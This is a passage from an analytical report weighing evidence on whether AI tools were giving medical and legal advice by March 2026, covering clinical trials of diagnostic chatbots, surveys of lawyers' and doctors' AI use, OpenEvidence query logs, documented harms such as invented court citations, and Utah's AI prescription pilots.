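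The notes did improve again. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool (1.28 to 2.36). The panel also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. As in Goh's trial, clinicians left much of the good advice unused. They followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

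### Patients on their own

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat. In its early studies, actors played the patients in simulated consultations like those in medical schools' practical exams, and AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was comparable to that of primary care doctors, or better in some respects. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the clinician received the transcript.

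AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment (90%, plus or minus about six points). Its first suggestion was right for 56%. Doctors who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

A doctor supervised every chat over a video link, ready to stop it. No chat had to be stopped, but on three occasions the supervisor clarified or corrected something, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. The study had no comparison group, and it excluded emergencies, pregnancy, mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. The clinicians could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis, and for 52 of the 98 patients no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis.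 Many of the researchers worked for Google.

The least favourable result for Altman's prediction came out five weeks before the deadline, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Between August and October 2024, the researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written case. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

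The chatbots did not help people choose where to seek care. Across all the groups, 43.0% of the choices were right, give or take 2 points. Chatbot users were worse at naming a relevant condition, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot (1.45 to 2.13). But when the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked the right level of care 56.3% of the time.

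The transcripts show where the knowledge went missing.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names one when given the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop happened largely because people left out relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of it. Users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16, whereas a doctor would have asked for them. The second drop happened because people could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users narrowed these to an average of 1.33, of which 38.7%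 were right, barely better than picking at random from the model's list.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

These were 2024 models, and the participants were not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully than they did, or less carefully. AMIE's design partly fixes the first drop because it asks follow-up questions, then summarises its understanding and invites corrections. But Brodeur and colleagues scored the diagnoses on AMIE's list, not how well patients understood them, so their study can't show whether AMIE fixes the second drop.

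### Where the experiments and the exams disagree

The experiments mostly support the exam results when the model gets all the information it needs at once. GPT-4 beat doctors on written cases, and o1-preview helped students most clearly with a document they already had. The Stanford audit is a partial exception because the products had to find the right law themselves, which a bar exam's performance test does not require.

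Exam scores are a poor predictor of outcomes that depend on what a person tells the model or does with its answer. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as their cases. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but in several instances a model scored over 80% on a condition while the people using it scored under 20%. Simulated patients were not a much better test. When GPT-4o played the user, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results did not predict which cases real people would find hard.

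Law students also had an advantage over patients because they were using AI to produce a document and knew enough to judge a draft. A patient who gets three possible diagnoses lacks the training to judge them, and even a correct diagnosis is only a step towards getting better. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway. At Penda, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, which left little room for better advice to improve their health.

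The evidence from medicine is mixed if the prediction means that AI would work independently of professionals. In Goh's study, doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 did alone, which suggests that professionals can fail to use good advice. Participants in Bean's study had no professional to help them and made even less use of the good advice they got.

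## How far lawyers, doctors and patients used these tools by 2026

By 2026, most American doctors had some form of AI in their practice, and most lawyers at law firms used it at work, but much of that use was for drafting and paperwork. Survey results vary widely because the surveys measured different things.

### Harvey and CoCounsel

Harvey began in 2022 with a test of GPT-3. Winston Weinberg, a first-year associate at a Los Angeles law firm, and Gabe Pereyra, a former DeepMind and Meta researcher, used the model to answer legal questions from Reddit. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, they showed 100 answers to three landlord-tenant lawyers without mentioning AI, and the lawyers were comfortable sending 86 of them to a client unedited. That is surprisingly good, given GPT-3's low scores on law questions. But the founders ran the test themselves, and the lawyers'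 approval doesn't establish that the answers were correct.

The pair emailed OpenAI's top lawyer. According to Fortune (2025), this led to a meeting with OpenAI's senior executives on 4 July 2022 and, soon afterwards, an investment. The $5 million round became public that November in LawSites' *Stealth Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises $5M in Round Led By OpenAI* (2022).

To use Harvey's tool for reviewing large sets of documents, a lawyer uploads the files, such as all the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. The lawyer then writes a list of questions or picks a ready-made one. A typical question is whether the other party can cancel the contract if the company is sold. A language model reads each file and fills in a table with a row for each document and a column for each question. Each answer links to the passage it is based on, so the lawyer can check it. The tool therefore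 does "contract analysis" and some higher-level legal interpretation.

Harvey had 337 legal clients in June 2025, according to Fortune's *Harvey raises $300 million at $5 billion valuation* (2025). Investors valued it at $8 billion that December and at $11 billion on 25 March 2026, nine days after Altman's deadline, as Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported. The client count is better evidence of use, because a valuation reflects what investors expect. By March 2026, Harvey was promoting agents, programs that carry out a whole legal workflow instead of answering one question at a time (Harvey, 2026).

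CoCounsel, which Casetext launched on GPT-4 in March 2023 and Thomson Reuters later bought, reached more ordinary firms. In a 2024 American Bar Association survey, 26% of lawyers were using or considering CoCounsel, while 5.9% were using or considering Harvey.

### How many lawyers used AI

The same association found that 11% of lawyers used AI in 2023 and 30% in 2024. LawSites, a blog on legal technology, pointed out that the 2024 survey did not define "artificial intelligence". Another 40% of the lawyers did not know whether their firm used it, so the true share may have been higher.

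The most detailed survey from before the deadline is by 8am, a company that sells software to law firms. In autumn 2025, 69% of its respondents used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 42% used legal-specific ones (LawSites, 2026). *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (Penton, 2026) reports a survey by the news service Law360 Pulse in which 70% of attorneys at law firms used AI at least once a week. It came out on 31 March 2026, 15 days after the deadline.

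The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which studies legal careers, found less use of these tools among people who graduated from law school in 2022. *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) puts the share at 54% in Canada and 48% in the United States. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports a much higher share, 94% of UK legal professionals in mid-2026.

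| Surveyor | Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association | 512 US lawyers in private practice | 2024 | Using "AI", undefined | 30% |
| 8am | Over 1,300 legal professionals, mostly in the US | Sept–Oct 2025 | General-purpose AI for work | 69% |
| 8am | The same people | Sept–Oct 2025 | Legal-specific AI | 42% |
| NALP | 409 graduates of Canadian law schools | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Essential to daily work, or regular use for specific tasks | 54% |
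| NALP | US law graduates | Published July 2026 | "Frequently" or "occasionally" | 48% |
| Law360 Pulse | Attorneys at law firms | Published March 2026 | At least once a week | 70% |
| LexisNexis | 543 UK legal professionals | Mid-2026 | "Adoption" | 94% |

Much of the spread comes from how use is defined. Among NALP's Canadian graduates, 54% used AI tools and another 30% had them but rarely used them, so counting both groups as users would raise the share to 84%. In 8am's survey, 28% used generative AI every day, 59% used it at least several times a week, and 81% used it at least occasionally.

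LexisNexis sells AI tools to lawyers, and people who answer a vendor's survey about AI are probably keener on it than average. Only about half of 8am's respondents were partners, a quarter were paralegals, and 45% of all respondents worked in solo practices. Large firms are barely represented, although they were the first to buy tools like Harvey.

8am's breakdown of tasks comes closest to measuring how many people used AI to read documents, which the headline figures don't cover. In it, 47% of those who used general-purpose tools summarised documents with them, or about 32% of all respondents (0.47 × 0.69). The share was also 47% among users of legal-specific tools, or about 20% of all respondents. Some people use both kinds, so between 32% and 52% of respondents had AI summarise documents. That is common enough to call routine in the profession, but it may not be a majority. The share who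 used AI to read documents is probably higher, because legal research also involves reading.

### Trying AI and rolling it out

Law firms adopted AI more slowly than the people who worked in them. In 8am's survey, 46% of firms had adopted general-purpose AI and 34% had adopted a legal-specific tool. Adoption was higher among mid-sized firms. LawSites' *Legal Industry Reaches AI Tipping Point* (2026) describes a SurePoint Technologies survey in which 63% of them had formally adopted generative AI. Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot was the most common choice.

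All 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that gave Bloomberg Law details of their technology said they had used legal-specific AI in 2025. But a firm counted even if only one department used it. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that a smaller share of attorneys used these tools than used older products such as electronic billing. Norton Rose Fulbright, a global firm, said 80% of its attorneys used them.

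The ranking company Best Law Firms used a stricter measure, asking whether firms had "fully implemented" generative AI across multiple practice areas. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers said yes in the survey published in November 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%. The March 2026 deadline fell between the two surveys, so most firms, including many large ones, had probably not fully implemented generative AI by then. In the earlier survey, 70% of firms were still exploring the technology or running pilots, according to Best Law Firms' *Law Firm AI ROI*.

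### What the 81% of doctors were doing

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is the best timed of the surveys here because it ran from 15 January to 2 February 2026, about six weeks before the prediction's deadline. It covered 1,692 physicians, and its summary reports that over 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023.

The 81% is for "awareness or use" and includes 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. The other 72% had at least one AI use in their practice, compared with 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, although the 2026 list of possible uses was slightly longer.

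| Use of AI in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

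Helping with a diagnosis clearly counts as medical advice, and drafting a reply to a patient's question usually does, but writing up a visit does not. Research summaries are a borderline case, because a doctor who asks for the standard treatment for a condition is asking for advice even if the answer is labeled a summary. On a strict definition, only about one doctor in five or six used AI for any single kind of advice, and on a looser one about two in five did.

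A smaller study, independent of any vendor, found similar overall use. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* reported that 36 of 54 inpatient clinicians at a US academic hospital (67%, 95% confidence interval 53% to 78%) used AI in their clinical work in August and September 2025.

### What doctors asked OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers clinical questions with citations to medical literature, some of it licensed from leading journals. It has logs of its use, which don't depend on people's memory and honesty as surveys do. It is free to licensed US clinicians, and drug and device companies pay for it through advertising.

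Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues studied about 271 million questions that US clinicians had asked OpenEvidence since January 2024, and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by purpose and found that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Diagnosis made up 13.9% of all questions, and about a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management.

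Doctors who asked these tools clinical questions were seeking medical advice in the ordinary sense, and many were asking about fields outside their own. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 35% to 88% of questions were outside the clinician's specialty, depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine the highest. A second opinion helps most on these questions, but they are also where the doctor is least able to spot a mistake.

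Altman's five-year deadline fell on 16 March 2026, so data from June 2026 come three months too late to test his prediction, but OpenEvidence has published counts from closer to that date. The company reported about 18 million consultations with US physicians in December 2025, and its chief executive told MedCity News (2026) in February that the figure was over 20 million a month. By April it was nearly 27 million, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). OpenEvidence (2026) counted a million consultations on 10 March alone.

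The same press release also claimed that most practising US physicians used the product daily, which the logs make very hard to believe. In an NBC News report that Currier (2026) quotes, the company said in May that its active US users included about 650,000 doctors, almost two-thirds of the total. That implies about a million US doctors, so a daily majority would be more than 500,000. But the JAMA study included only 556,200 physicians over two and a half years. The 703,265 monthly users also include nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If physicians made up the same share of monthly users as of everyone in the study (58%), about 411,000 of them used OpenEvidence in June 2026. That is roughly 40% of US doctors, close to the 39% who told the American Medical Association that they used AI for research summaries.

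The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) notes that three of the study's authors worked for OpenEvidence and that JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company. The study did not check whether the answers were right or whether patients benefited. The article adds that most published tests of medical AI cover diagnosis and exam questions, whereas doctors mostly ask about treatment.

### Patients asking for themselves

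In *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare. One in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so each week. These figures are OpenAI's own counts of its users, and they include questions about insurance and bills as well as medical advice. Even if only a quarter of the 40 million wanted advice about their health, that would be 10 million people a day.

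An independent poll by the health research organisation KFF in mid-2024 found a lower figure, with 17% of US adults using AI chatbots at least once a month for health information and advice. Chatbot use grew a great deal over the next 20 months, so the share was probably higher by the deadline.

The advice these people received was not always safe. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of true emergencies. Errors in Bean's trial often came from the user, but they can also come from the tool.

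*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes harm to a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older ChatGPT model what could replace chloride, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, though a doctor presumably would have.

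In October 2026, seven months after the prediction's five-year deadline, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Their complaints allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. No court has yet tested that allegation.

### False citations and the rules on advice

Invented court cases are the best-documented failure of AI in legal work. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025, four months before the deadline. Many entries involve people representing themselves, which is evidence that the public was also using chatbots for legal work.

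The count omits false citations that nobody noticed, and it can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. But it does show that some lawyers filed AI's work without reading the cases it cited. Even Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in New York, had to apologise to a bankruptcy judge for an error-ridden filing, Bloomberg Law reported in June 2026. According to LexisNexis, the share of UK legal professionals worried about inaccurate output rose from 57% in early 2024 to 83% in mid-2026, even as more of them adopted AI. In the same survey, 77% said AI was causing clients or the public to misinterpret the law.

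OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 bars people from using its products to provide tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". ChatGPT continued to answer health and legal questions, and three months later OpenAI was publicising how many people asked them. In practice, the policy restricts businesses that want to replace a lawyer or doctor with ChatGPT far more than it restricts individuals asking for advice. It still matters if the prediction is read as meaning that AI would do this work without professionals, because the leading developer did not permit that kind of replacement at the deadline.

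### Prescriptions in Utah

On 6 January 2026, ten weeks before the prediction's deadline, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers nearly 200 common medications. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI has legal authority to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. A renewal is an easier decision than a first prescription, since a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, but deciding whether a patient should stay on a medicine is still medical advice.

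Since 5 October 2026, a later pilot in Utah has gone further by letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI chooses from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for patients 101 to 500, and then checks only a weekly sample.
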